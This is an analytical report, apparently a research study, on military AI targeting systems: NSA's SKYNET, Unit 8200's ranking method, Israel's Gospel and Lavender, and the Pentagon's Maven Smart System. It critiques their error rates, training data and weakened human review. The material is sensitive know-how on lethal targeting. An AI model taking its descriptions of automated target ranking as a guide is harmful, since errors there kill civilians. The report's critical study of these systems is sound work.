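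The researchers also do not say whether they removed the extra phones before counting how many of the top 500 were already under surveillance. If they did not, part of the rise from 5 to 21 may come from phones that the model had trained on. Even if they did, the status of the other 479 phones is unknown, and surveillance of the 21 does not prove that they belonged to couriers. The researchers called the result "hopefully indicative" of good performance in real use and described their findings as preliminary.

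In one case, the model did not distinguish a journalist with militant contacts from a militant. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the top score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan. The Intercept (2015) reported that he was Al Jazeera's longtime bureau chief in Islamabad and had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide about him notes his employer but labels him a member of al-Qaeda and gives a watch-list number. The Intercept reported that the basis for that label was unclear and published his objection to the surveillance.

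A reporter who meets militants may well travel much as their couriers do, so the model may have measured the resemblance correctly. But it had little chance of learning to tell reporters from couriers, because hardly any of the 100,000 random phone users it learned from would have been reporters covering al-Qaeda.

### The dispute over SKYNET

Patrick Ball, a data scientist who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the NSA's method in a 2016 Ars Technica article by Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup. Privacy International's summary of the article, *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, quotes him calling the method "ridiculously optimistic". Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his reasons, which were that there were very few known terrorists with which to train and test the model, and that the NSA's assessment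 was worthless if it used the same records for both.

Ball is right about the numbers. Verhelst and colleagues explain that the more features a dataset has, the more meaningless correlations a model will find in it. If 80 features were each decided by a coin toss, two or three would, on average, be the same for all six couriers in a training set.

The slides partly resolve his second point, which is conditional. The researchers left each courier out of the training data before scoring that courier. But they used 100,000 random phones in training and 100,000 in testing, without saying whether these were different phones. If they were the same, the false alarm rate of 0.18% is too low, because a random forest classifies its own training examples almost perfectly. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reports that the NSA does not appear to have tested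 the system on new data, which overstates the problem, since each courier was left out of training. In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, Ball more mildly called random forests a good algorithm, the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate, all of which the slides support.

Nextgov and Popular Science multiply 0.18% by 55 million to get about 99,000 people wrongly flagged. The NSA's later rate of 0.008% would give 4,400. Even at that lower rate, if 200 of the phones belonged to couriers, only about one in 45 of the phones above the threshold would be a courier's. But the NSA is not known to have drawn up a list matching either figure. The researchers looked at the top 500 phones, and the slides don't indicate that anyone acted on every phone above the threshold.

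Drone strikes in Pakistan had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people since 2004, and the US government had classified most of them as extremists. The gravest claim, suggested in Privacy International's summary, is that they may have been innocent. Some may well have been, but the slides are poor evidence for it. They describe preliminary research from eight years after the strikes began, and they do not mention strikes. An intelligence service may also prefer to follow couriers rather than kill them. The United States had found bin Laden the year before by tracing one.

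Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Martin Robbins of the Guardian questioned whether and how SKYNET's results had fed into targeting decisions. The article argues that officials probably did not choose targets from such a program alone, and more likely used metadata analysis as one source among several. Jim Treinen, a security researcher interviewed by SC Magazine, also expected humans to make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". These are informed guesses. The second set of slides mentions a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises travel reports, but does not show what happened to the people given the highest priority.

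The reply to the critics is correct that no published document shows a strike based on SKYNET's output alone. But a model can contribute to a wrong decision without being the only source for it, and the reply leaves open how much weight analysts gave the output when they combined it with other intelligence. Just Security considers that the more pertinent question.

### From known suspects to new ones

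The NSA slides describe an experiment, whereas the Unit 8200 talk that Human Rights Watch links to Lavender was about a system already in use. Israeli newspapers identify the speaker only as Colonel Yoav, commander of the unit's data science and AI centre. He gave the talk at a conference at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. The Guardian also reported on it.

The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* quotes the colonel describing the method. The unit starts with "original subgroups", identifies their close circle of personal connections, calculates features, ranks the results and sets thresholds. It then uses intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm.

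Starting from personal connections, the opposite of the NSA's choice, narrows the search to a pool that probably contains a higher share of members than the general population. This raises precision if the error rates stay the same. But the pool will also include many of the members' brothers, neighbours and workmates, who resemble them in many ways, so the false positive rate within it is probably higher. Which effect is larger depends on figures that the colonel is not reported to have given.

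Press accounts differ on whom the system searched. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reports that it uses a list of previously incriminated people to find other dangerous people. Ynetnews reports that it picked out leaders of rocket units from a large pool of known militants. A mistake in the first task could single out a civilian, whereas a mistake in the second would usually single out a militant of the wrong rank. Human Rights Watch quotes the colonel's phrase "for finding new terrorists", which supports the first account, but the unit may have used the system for both tasks.

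He said the new methods helped to produce 200 new targets in ten days during the fighting of May 2021, when similar work had at times taken almost a year. He also cited successes against a Hamas missile commander and an anti-tank unit. The reports do not say how many people the system flagged but officers rejected, or how many were found after an attack not to be members. They also omit the thresholds and the size of the population searched.

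The unit also updated its systems 150 times in those ten days. Many of the updates may have been ordinary bug fixes, but if some changed the features or thresholds, test results from the first day would not have applied to the system in use on the tenth.

### The records of rejected targets

Officers' feedback can improve a model only if someone records it. JINSA's *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021) found that the Israeli military had not kept the most useful feedback. JINSA, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, and retired American generals, admirals and military legal experts wrote the report. They admired most of what they saw, and judged that AI and analysts working together had produced target folders that were much more detailed, accurate and timely than those from the 2014 war.

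They noted that the military lacked data to train its algorithms on what is not a target, because it had not kept records of cases that analysts had examined and rejected. The admission carries some weight because it comes from a friendly source. The passage does not name a system, but Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, links the missing data to the Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends targets to analysts, and reports that it had biased the system's training.

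Developers could fill the gap with random buildings, much as the NSA used random phones, but these are poor substitutes for buildings that analysts investigated and rejected. In the invented example, a farm machinery repair yard scored higher than the workshop. A model trained on drone stores and random houses can learn that houses have few lorries outside at night, but it learns little about telling a drone store from a repair yard, because few of its negative examples are repair yards. An analyst who had investigated the yard and rejected it would have supplied the kind of example the model lacked. Rejected cases are also the best material for a test, since a model can have a very low false positive rate on ordinary houses and still misclassify most of the buildings that an analyst would find hard to judge.

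This makes one of JINSA's favourable claims doubtful. The report describes a "virtuous cycle" in which the algorithms found patterns in existing data and so became faster and better at detecting more targets. The algorithms may have improved, but a system without examples of non-targets would also propose more targets if it had become less discriminating, and the number of proposals alone is not enough to tell which happened. The report calls the intelligence accurate without giving a measurement, and it does not say how many proposals analysts rejected.

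Blaise Misztal, a vice president of JINSA, told Brumfiel in December 2023 that he hoped the military had since fixed the problem. The colonel's remark about feedback suggests that Unit 8200 was by then recording officers' judgements for at least one tool. Such records would help, although any mistakes in them would be treated as correct in the next round of training.

### Tests of object recognition

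Errors in recognising objects are easier to measure, because people can often establish what an image shows. The best-known figures are for the Pentagon's Maven software. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

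Military Times gives these figures in the present tense in an article about the 2026 war with Iran, but they describe software from 2024 or earlier. Image recognition models can change a great deal in two years, so the figures cannot show whether Maven performs well or badly now.

Even as a record of past performance, the 60% is hard to interpret. It could be a detection rate, in which case Maven missed 40 of every 100 rocket launchers. It could also be precision, in which case 40 of every 100 objects that Maven marked as launchers were something else, such as lorries, which may then be listed as possible targets. The article does not give the threshold, describe the images or say how long the analysts had to study them. A comparison with analysts on equal terms would also leave out the main reason for using the software, which is to search images that no analyst has time to open.

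The drop in bad conditions is probably more useful to a commander than the 60% average, because an officer who knew only the average would trust the software far too much on a foggy morning. The officer would also need to know whether someone checks each detection against the original image. That check would catch many false detections but would not reveal launchers the software had missed.

An earlier test shows why the software's confidence cannot replace such knowledge. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, told Defense One about an experimental targeting model that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. "It was confidently wrong," he said. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The Military Times account of the case does not give the number of images or identify the objects in them. If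 the 25% refers to the model's detections, three in four were wrong, while an officer who trusted the model's confidence would have expected one in ten to be wrong.

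## What Israeli officers and the Israeli army say about Lavender and the Gospel

The Israeli army's two best-known targeting systems are the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other sites, and Lavender, which rates people. The army has not published error rates for either. Most of what outsiders know about their use in Gaza comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists, and the army disputes much of what they said.

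### Who spoke, and to whom

+972 Magazine, an Israeli and Palestinian outlet that opposes the occupation, published the two main investigations with its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. *'A mass assassination factory'* (November 2023), which covers the Gospel, is based on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. Abraham's *'Lavender'* (April 2024) reports the accounts of six intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked with AI-generated targets themselves.

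*'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) covered the Lavender testimony for the Guardian at almost the same time as Abraham's report. It does not confirm Abraham's report, because both rely on the same officers, as The Conversation pointed out. Fortune (2024) cautioned that the officers were unnamed and that it could not verify their account.

The testimony is still stronger than a single leak. Abraham often says how many officers support a claim, such as four for the length of Lavender's list and three for the choice of unguided bombs. Not all of the officers wanted to condemn the software. B., a senior officer, said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another defended the use of Lavender's lists as a reasonable way to save time. But all six officers chose to talk, and B. did so partly because he had come to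 believe that the bombing policy endangered Israelis, so their accounts cannot show how common a practice was across the army.

### The shortage of targets

Sources told +972 Magazine that the Israeli air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks of fighting in 2014, and again after ten days in 2021. Israel had announced a Targets Directorate in 2019 to produce more targets, according to *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank.

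Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet that the directorate had hundreds of officers and soldiers and relied on AI. The Jewish Press (2024) dates the interview to 30 June 2023. Kochavi said that once the directorate was running in the war of May 2021, it produced 100 new targets a day, whereas in the past the army had at times produced 50 a year for Gaza.

Kochavi's figures imply a 730-fold increase, but he was comparing the peak of a war with slow years of peace. The Unit 8200 colonel's figure for the same war, 200 new targets in ten days, is a fifth of Kochavi's rate, possibly because he counted only what his own unit's tools had found. An Israeli lecturer whom Brumfiel interviewed estimated that 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and that the Gospel might produce 200 in 10 to 12 days, which would make the software 50 to 120 times as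 fast. None of these figures comes with a count of the targets that turned out to be wrong.

Israel also struck targets at a faster pace, from 1,500 in 11 days in 2021 (about 140 a day) to 15,000 in the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023 (about 430 a day), according to army figures reported by +972 Magazine. In a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, two people familiar with the operation said that the Gospel refilled the army's target bank quickly enough for the campaign to continue without a break.

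A source who worked in the directorate compared it to a factory and told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Staff can raise the number of targets by accepting weaker evidence.

### From a proposed site to a strike

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, searches intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks for military sites. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the Washington Post's findings, reports that its output includes the coordinates of tunnels and rockets. Soldiers used image recognition to find tiny changes across years of satellite pictures, such as disturbed farmland where Hamas might have buried a launcher. A former military leader who had worked on the systems said this cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

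An analyst then vets the recommendation, and a senior officer adds it to the target bank. Brumfiel reported that an army post of 2 November 2023 similarly described the system recommending a target and a human analyst deciding whether to pass it on. Accounts differ on how carefully the analyst checks the target. A former intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that a person goes over every target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them".

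The Gospel also recommends the homes of suspected militants as targets. An analyst can compare two satellite pictures to see whether someone has been digging, but can't tell from a picture of a house whether the man living there belongs to Hamas, so the recommendation is no more reliable than an earlier judgement about him.

Each file for a home contains an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. One source explained that under a general directive of "Collateral Damage 5", staff could attack any target with an estimate of five or less. When commanders raise the limit, staff can therefore immediately attack more targets whose files are already finished, without any new intelligence about the people in them. A security official who had worked on earlier campaigns recalled that in his time, a home with an estimate of five was approved only if a senior Hamas commander lived there.

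### From a rating to a strike

Before October 2023, according to Abraham's sources, the army used the term "human target" only for senior militants, whom it could kill at home even if civilians were present. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was senior and find out where he lived and when he was there. Staff could do this by hand for a few dozen men. After 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target, regardless of rank. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members and did not know who they were.

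In this account, commanders first decided to attack junior militants, and Lavender made it feasible to carry out that decision by supplying the names. In a later article, +972 Magazine made the related argument that human agency remained central to Israel's AI-powered warfare.

Lavender uses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rates almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Its developers trained it on data about known members. A source who had worked with them said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included in the training data employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. If he is right, the developers trained Lavender to identify some civilians as militants.

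B. said the system listed 37,000 people at its peak. The number changed constantly because it depended on the threshold. On days when the staff ran out of people with high enough ratings, they attacked people with lower ones, while superiors shouted at them for more targets. When the definition of an operative was broadest, the list began to include police officers and civil defence personnel.

Before the army attacked a man on the list whom it took to be a junior militant, an officer checked that the target was male, usually by listening to a voice. The armed wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B., one of the officers, estimated that this check took about 20 seconds per target, and did it dozens of times a day. The check could not catch a civilian man whom Lavender had rated wrongly. An assessment of the expected civilian deaths still followed.

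Next, an officer entered the man into a tracking program such as "Where's Daddy?", which followed thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them entered his family's house. The officers said the army preferred to attack people at home because they were easier to find there. At first the programs tracked several thousand people, including Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One source said that within weeks they tracked everyone Lavender had marked. Another source added about 1,200 people to the programs on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

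Lavender assesses whether a man is a militant and "Where's Daddy?" locates him, so an attack can go wrong even when Lavender's rating is correct. One officer described a target whom staff had located at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., after the man had moved his family elsewhere. Two other families with children were inside.

The officers differ on how long these practices lasted. E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and the source who described the trackers' expansion placed it around the time ground troops entered Gaza, a few weeks in. If E. is right, most of the bombing of junior militants came before the approval, so the approval cannot explain it. A., however, remembered the permissive rules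 lasting for most of his service. Both may have accurately described what they saw from different rooms. Still, these dates make it hard to attribute the deaths in the first two weeks to Lavender.

### What the 90% figure covers

The approval came after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The figure therefore measures precision, which is much more useful than overall accuracy would be. By this account, the army ran the right kind of test, which many users of such models fail to do.

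If the 90% figure held for the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it would have been there by mistake. With a sample of 300 people, the true precision would probably be between 87% and 93%, which means 2,600 to 4,800 mistakes. What the staff tested raises more serious doubts than the sample size does.

The list reached 37,000 names when the rating threshold was low, and Abraham does not report what the threshold was when the staff drew their sample. If it was higher then, precision probably fell as the army added people with lower ratings.

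The size of Lavender's list is a reason to doubt that 90% of its names were correct. That would be 33,300 of the 37,000 names, while Israel estimated Hamas's membership in Gaza at about 30,000, according to +972 Magazine. Lavender also looked for members of Islamic Jihad, so 33,300 is possible, but the model would have had to find nearly every member of both groups, including thousands whom Israel had never tracked. If the two groups had 38,000 members between them and Lavender found an impressive 80% of these, the list would contain 30,400 members and 6,600 other people, and its precision would be 82%. A broad definition of membership would also explain the 33,300 figure, but some of the "correct" names would then belong to police officers and clerks.

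That problem affects the sample too. Abraham describes the test as one of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere treats the remaining 10% as people outside its military wing. These standards differ, since a civil defence worker on the Hamas government's payroll might count as affiliated but would be outside the military wing. One of the officers complained that nobody had settled where the boundary lay, and asked whether it included someone who had left the organisation or who helped it without a salary.

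The test may also have missed the most common mistake. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. Staff who check a name against a file can confirm that the named man belongs to Hamas without discovering that somebody else now carries his phone. If 90% of the names are right, 90% of those men still have their phones, and 80% of these are still at home when the bomb falls, a militant would be in the house in only about 65% of the attacks. The percentages for phones and for being at home are invented, but if the officers' accounts are true, some attacks certainly missed the militant for these reasons.

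The sample could also have overstated the error rate, if the checkers counted some real members as mistakes because they could not confirm them. The figure of 3,700 is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and an attack on one man could kill many people who were never on it.

### The checks that the army dropped

Before the approval, Lavender was an auxiliary tool, and its output was one item among others that an officer had to corroborate. Afterwards, the sources said, officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the system had chosen someone. One source said that under the protocol, even if you did not know that the machine was right about a person, you knew that "statistically it's fine". A precision of 90% means that one person in ten on the list should not be there, but it does not help an officer identify those people,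 which was the purpose of the check.

Evidence about location also became weaker. A source told +972 Magazine that the army carried out attacks knowing only the wide area where a phone might be, when a little more work would have given a more exact position.

Software also estimated how many civilians were in a house, according to Abraham's sources. In earlier wars, staff had spent a long time establishing who was inside. The software now took the number of people who had lived there before the war, based on the building's size and a list of residents, and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If that share was half, a house of ten people counted as five. Such an estimate can be right on average but wrong for almost every house, since one family may leave while the next stays and takes in relatives. Under a limit of five civilians, officers could attack a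 house counted as five even if ten or twenty people were inside. One officer recalled bombing a house where, unknown to the staff, several families were hiding together.

The Jerusalem Post describes a somewhat different method, in which software combines image recognition on drone footage with smartphone data. The army may have used both methods. Human Rights Watch concluded that four of the army's digital tools in Gaza, including Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?", used faulty data and inexact approximations.

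Finally, the officers said that the army stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. After earlier assassinations, intelligence staff found out whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Now the air force reported whether it had destroyed the building, and the staff did not check who had died. This saved time but removed the main opportunity to learn whether the 90% figure still held. That figure came from a single test early in a war in which people were constantly moving house and changing phones.

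An officer who copied names from Lavender's list into a tracking program knew where they came from. Abraham does not report whether the target file still distinguished a software rating from an analyst's finding when it reached the person who authorised the bombing. If it did not, that person could have mistaken a model's guess for corroborated intelligence.

### The army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) sent the Guardian a statement in April 2024 and also published it on its website. The IDF denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It said that the software it does use only assists analysts, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own further restrictions.

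The army called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It said the database provides up-to-date information on the military operatives of terrorist organisations and is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack.

In the rest of its statement, the army said that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets and that its legal policy had not changed during the war. It said that its procedures require the military advantage and expected civilian harm to be assessed individually for each target, not by category, and that commanders judge proportionality on the information they have before a strike. According to the army, it estimates civilian harm by various methods, chooses its munitions accordingly, and does not attack when the expected harm is excessive. It described unguided bombs as standard weapons, which its pilots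 release at a point that the aircraft's systems calculate, and said that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields, said that it investigates exceptional incidents, and rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

*Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024) opens with a sentence that is missing from the version on the army's website. In it, the army called some of the claims "baseless in fact", without specifying which, and said that others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. In a separate reply to Abraham, it denied that a kill list existed and called its systems auxiliary tools for officers who incriminate targets. According to UPI (2024), army spokesman Nadav Shoshani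 defended the use of Lavender again on 7 April.

### Whether both accounts can be true

Much of the army's statement is about what directives require, while the officers described what people did in particular weeks. An army can require analysts to examine every target and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on one. The statement, from April 2024, also used the present tense to say what the army "does not" do. By then, according to Abraham's sources, the army had stopped producing junior targets in bulk, partly because of American pressure.

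The officers' and the army's accounts still conflict on two points, one of which is civilian deaths. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army set a fixed number of civilians who could be killed for each junior militant targeted, without weighing each case. One officer said the limit was up to 15, and the other said up to 20. The army said that it does not make such assessments by category. A gap between rules and practice would not explain this conflict, because the officers were describing an authorisation from above.

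The officers and the army also disagree about what Lavender is. Software that only cross-references sources would join records about the same person, but the officers described software that rates people by their resemblance to known militants, which is a prediction in the ordinary sense. The army's position is also hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 colonel's description of ranking results and setting thresholds, unless he was describing a different tool or one the army had since abandoned. A database could hold scores that another program had calculated, in which case "simply a database" would be accurate but would omit the scoring. This is speculation, but it would explain why both sides sound so certain.

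*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, presents both the critics' case and the army's. For the army's case, it cites Mimran and Dahan, who regard the tools' output as a very preliminary stage, followed by review in a target room. This matches the public descriptions of the Gospel and what the officers said about targeting senior commanders, which was still thought worth an officer's time. For junior militants, however, the officers complained that the later review had shrunk to a check of the target's sex. The Conversation quotes an officer who called human review of every target "not feasible at all".

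The Royal United Services Institute changed its view as the reporting came in. Its first analysis urged caution about the Gospel's capabilities and described its role in targeting as limited. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written nearly nine months into the war, conceded that the Lavender reports had challenged many of those assumptions. It concluded that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, and it found no sign of a process for correcting the model in use. It added that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders.

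The officers' account, that the army used a model to rate people and attacked some of them after very little checking, is more persuasive than the army's denial. It is specific, includes admissions against the officers' interest, and matches a method that an army colonel had described in public. The numbers are less certain, because the 20-second figure came from one man and the 90% figure came from a test whose records nobody outside the army has seen.

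### What the officers understood

The army's procedure left officers knowing little about the data behind a proposal, because it no longer required them to look at it. Some could have looked, and did so for senior targets. More recent systems may give officers less data to check. According to internal army documents that Haaretz obtained in 2026, Hermes 450 and Hermes 900 drones carry software called Server in the Sky, which analyses camera and sensor data on board, detects and classifies targets, and determines whether to send the information to a command centre or to forces in the field. Haaretz reported that the army used it extensively in Gaza. Analysts can normally check object recognition against the image, but they cannot easily do so for a detection that the software never sent. If the software sent only the part of the image showing a vehicle, they also cannot easily tell what was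 around it.

The officers understood Lavender's general logic fairly well. They knew that it learned from known militants and looked for similar people, and several could list the kinds of people it mistook for militants: relatives, police officers, and men who shared a name and nickname with a militant. A source who had worked with the developers said that the training data included civil defence workers. An officer at a targeting desk might never have heard this, although it would have explained why such workers kept appearing on the list.

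The officers knew Lavender's measured reliability better than anything else about it, and this knowledge did the most harm. They had only one figure, 90% from one sample, with no breakdown by threshold, district or how recently someone had confirmed who was carrying the phone. B. said that the system had "proven itself". Without the test, the staff might have kept checking people individually. The 90% figure gave them a reason to stop, and after that they had no way to notice if reliability fell.

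The officers were not required to ask why Lavender had given a particular man his rating, and none of them described a display that would have shown the reason. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

All of this testimony concerns intelligence officers. Abraham does not identify any of his sources as the commanders who approved the use of Lavender, set the limits on civilian deaths and demanded more targets. Someone senior knew about the 90% accuracy figure and judged it good enough. The testimony does not show whether that person asked about the threshold, the definition of an operative or the phones.

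## How the Maven Smart System changes the work of intelligence staffs

Outsiders know Lavender mainly through officers who criticised it, but most public information about the Maven Smart System, the main US platform for finding and striking targets, comes from its supporters. Officials and the company that builds Maven demonstrate it at conferences, and most of the published figures come from people who want the armed forces to use it more. These figures show how fast the work has become, but seldom how often it goes wrong.

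### From drone footage to one screen

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon took over as the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, distinguishes Maven from the Maven Smart System. Maven is the wider programme, which includes models that recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the software platform where staff see those models' output together with other intelligence.

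The platform took shape in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps started in 2020. John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, told a conference that the original aim was to find potential targets with machine learning and pass them digitally to a shooter (MeriTalk, 2024). *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how developers and soldiers revised the software together in 90-day cycles. The first test did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), but by 2022 the system was central to the corps's targeting. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for it.

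The number of Maven users is less certain. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over much of Maven in 2023. Its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced 20,000 active users in May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). CSIS estimates about 80,000 users a year later, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. But Markham (2026), the agency's deputy director, told Congress in March 2026 that NGA Maven had just over 30,000. The two counts may cover different software. If not, growth has been much slower than Palantir claims.

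### What the platform does with a workshop

Suppose US staff use the platform to look for the invented armed group's drone store. Data about the town arrive from many feeds, such as satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used 179 feeds in 2024, according to CSIS, which cites *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. A vision model finds the lorries outside the workshop and draws a yellow box around each one, and an analyst confirms or rejects each label. The platform shows the lorries, the intercepted phone call and the positions of friendly units on one map.

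An analyst then nominates the workshop as a target, and the software sends the nomination to the people who decide whether to strike it. An algorithm proposes aircraft or artillery for the strike, and in the Pentagon's public demonstrations the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Once someone with authority approves the strike, the user can send the order from the same screen. The software can also store the damage assessment.

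Palantir has not published its algorithms, so the last column of this table is partly an inference from the demonstrations.

| Step | What the software does | What the step relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Feeds | Brings in images, signals and reports | Moving records, although some feeds carry another model's output |
| Object detection | Marks lorries, launchers or aircraft | Correlation between pixels and labels |
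| Fusion | Puts reports on one map | Mostly matching places and times; a learned model may decide that two reports concern the same object |
| Nomination | Sends a candidate and its file to reviewers | Moving records; any ranking may use a learned score or a written formula |
| Pairing | Ranks the forces that could strike | In demonstrations, calculations of distance, fuel and time |
| Order and assessment | Sends the order and stores the damage report | Moving records |
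| Language models | Answer questions, summarise, look for patterns in detections | Correlation between words, applied to the output of the other steps |

Only object detection and the language models clearly rely on correlation. The steps that only move or display records add no evidence about what is in the workshop, but they probably account for much of the time saved. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that staffs used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled people moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief was putting the number of systems Maven had replaced at "six, eight, ten". This improves office work, but wrong labels now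 reach the people who plan strikes as quickly as correct ones.

Object detection may also become harder to check. ExecutiveGov (2025) quotes Whitworth on training new models for "pieces of equipment or even behaviors". An analyst can check a box marked "lorry" against the picture more easily than one marked "loading weapons", which relies on a guess about what is in the crates.

### Language models and agents

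The Pentagon added a language model, Anthropic's Claude, to the platform in late 2024. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can use the combined system to list targets of a given kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the NGA, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions.

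These uses differ in how easily an officer can check the result. If an officer asks for every known radar station in a province, the model may only have to turn the request into a database search, which a colleague can repeat. If the officer asks which stations matter most, or what the enemy is planning, the answer depends on text the model composed. There may be no record to compare that answer with, and it could be worded as confidently as the list of stations.

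Agent tools carry out several such steps in a row. In March 2026 Palantir described loading detections from drone sensors into an agent, which then recommended what to do next. The phrase "within seconds" in the headline of Tucker's June 2026 report describes how soon an agent's target options appear, not their quality. A reviewer would need a log of what the agent searched, compared and discarded to check its list. The reviewer can see a mistaken inclusion on the list itself, but not a report that the agent passed over.

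Maven's underlying model can also change. In 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is challenging in court, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. A replacement model will make somewhat different mistakes, so staff who had learned where Claude was unreliable will have to learn where the new model is unreliable.

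### What the speed figures measure

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives the best-known figures, which come from Manson. The system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. CSIS cites an unnamed NGA official who said that computer vision made targeting ten times as fast and that language models made it five times faster again. The official was speaking to Manson for her book, so the two accounts don't independently confirm each other, as both come from one reporter and possibly from one interview.

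"Process" could mean that staff looked at a detection or nominated a target, or that a commander approved it. It almost certainly does not mean striking 5,000 targets in a day. CSIS says Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Klare cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Strike rates also depend on aircraft and munitions, so they are a poor measure of the software.

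The claim that 20 people can do the work of 2,000 has a better source. Probasco and her team interviewed people involved with Maven between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended a development exercise. She reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's cell for urgent targets, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". This is a single finding, though CSIS repeats it, as do Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco.

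Probasco does not publish the measure of performance, and the two staff counts may not cover the same kinds of work. The 20 people sat in the cell, while the 2,000 may include staff elsewhere who supported the 2003 cell, as the contractors, engineers and imagery analysts behind Maven support the 20. The corps also fired at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell worked in a war against an enemy hiding among civilians. Because the organisers of an exercise know where the targets are, they could have counted how many of the cell's choices were wrong. If they did, the result is not public.

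The NGA's own figures measure effort and output. Markham told Congress that, according to the combatant commands, Maven had cut the time to detect objects of interest "by as much as 80 percent in some cases", a best-case figure. He also said that automated tools do about 30% of basic analytic work. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) cited a nearly eightfold rise in key publication rates over three years, but he listed it among the agency's general accomplishments, and the rise may have many causes.

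The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* web page lists improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". This could describe an aim or an achievement. Maven was much less accurate than human analysts in the only public test figures, which date from 2024 or earlier.

### The case for faster staff work

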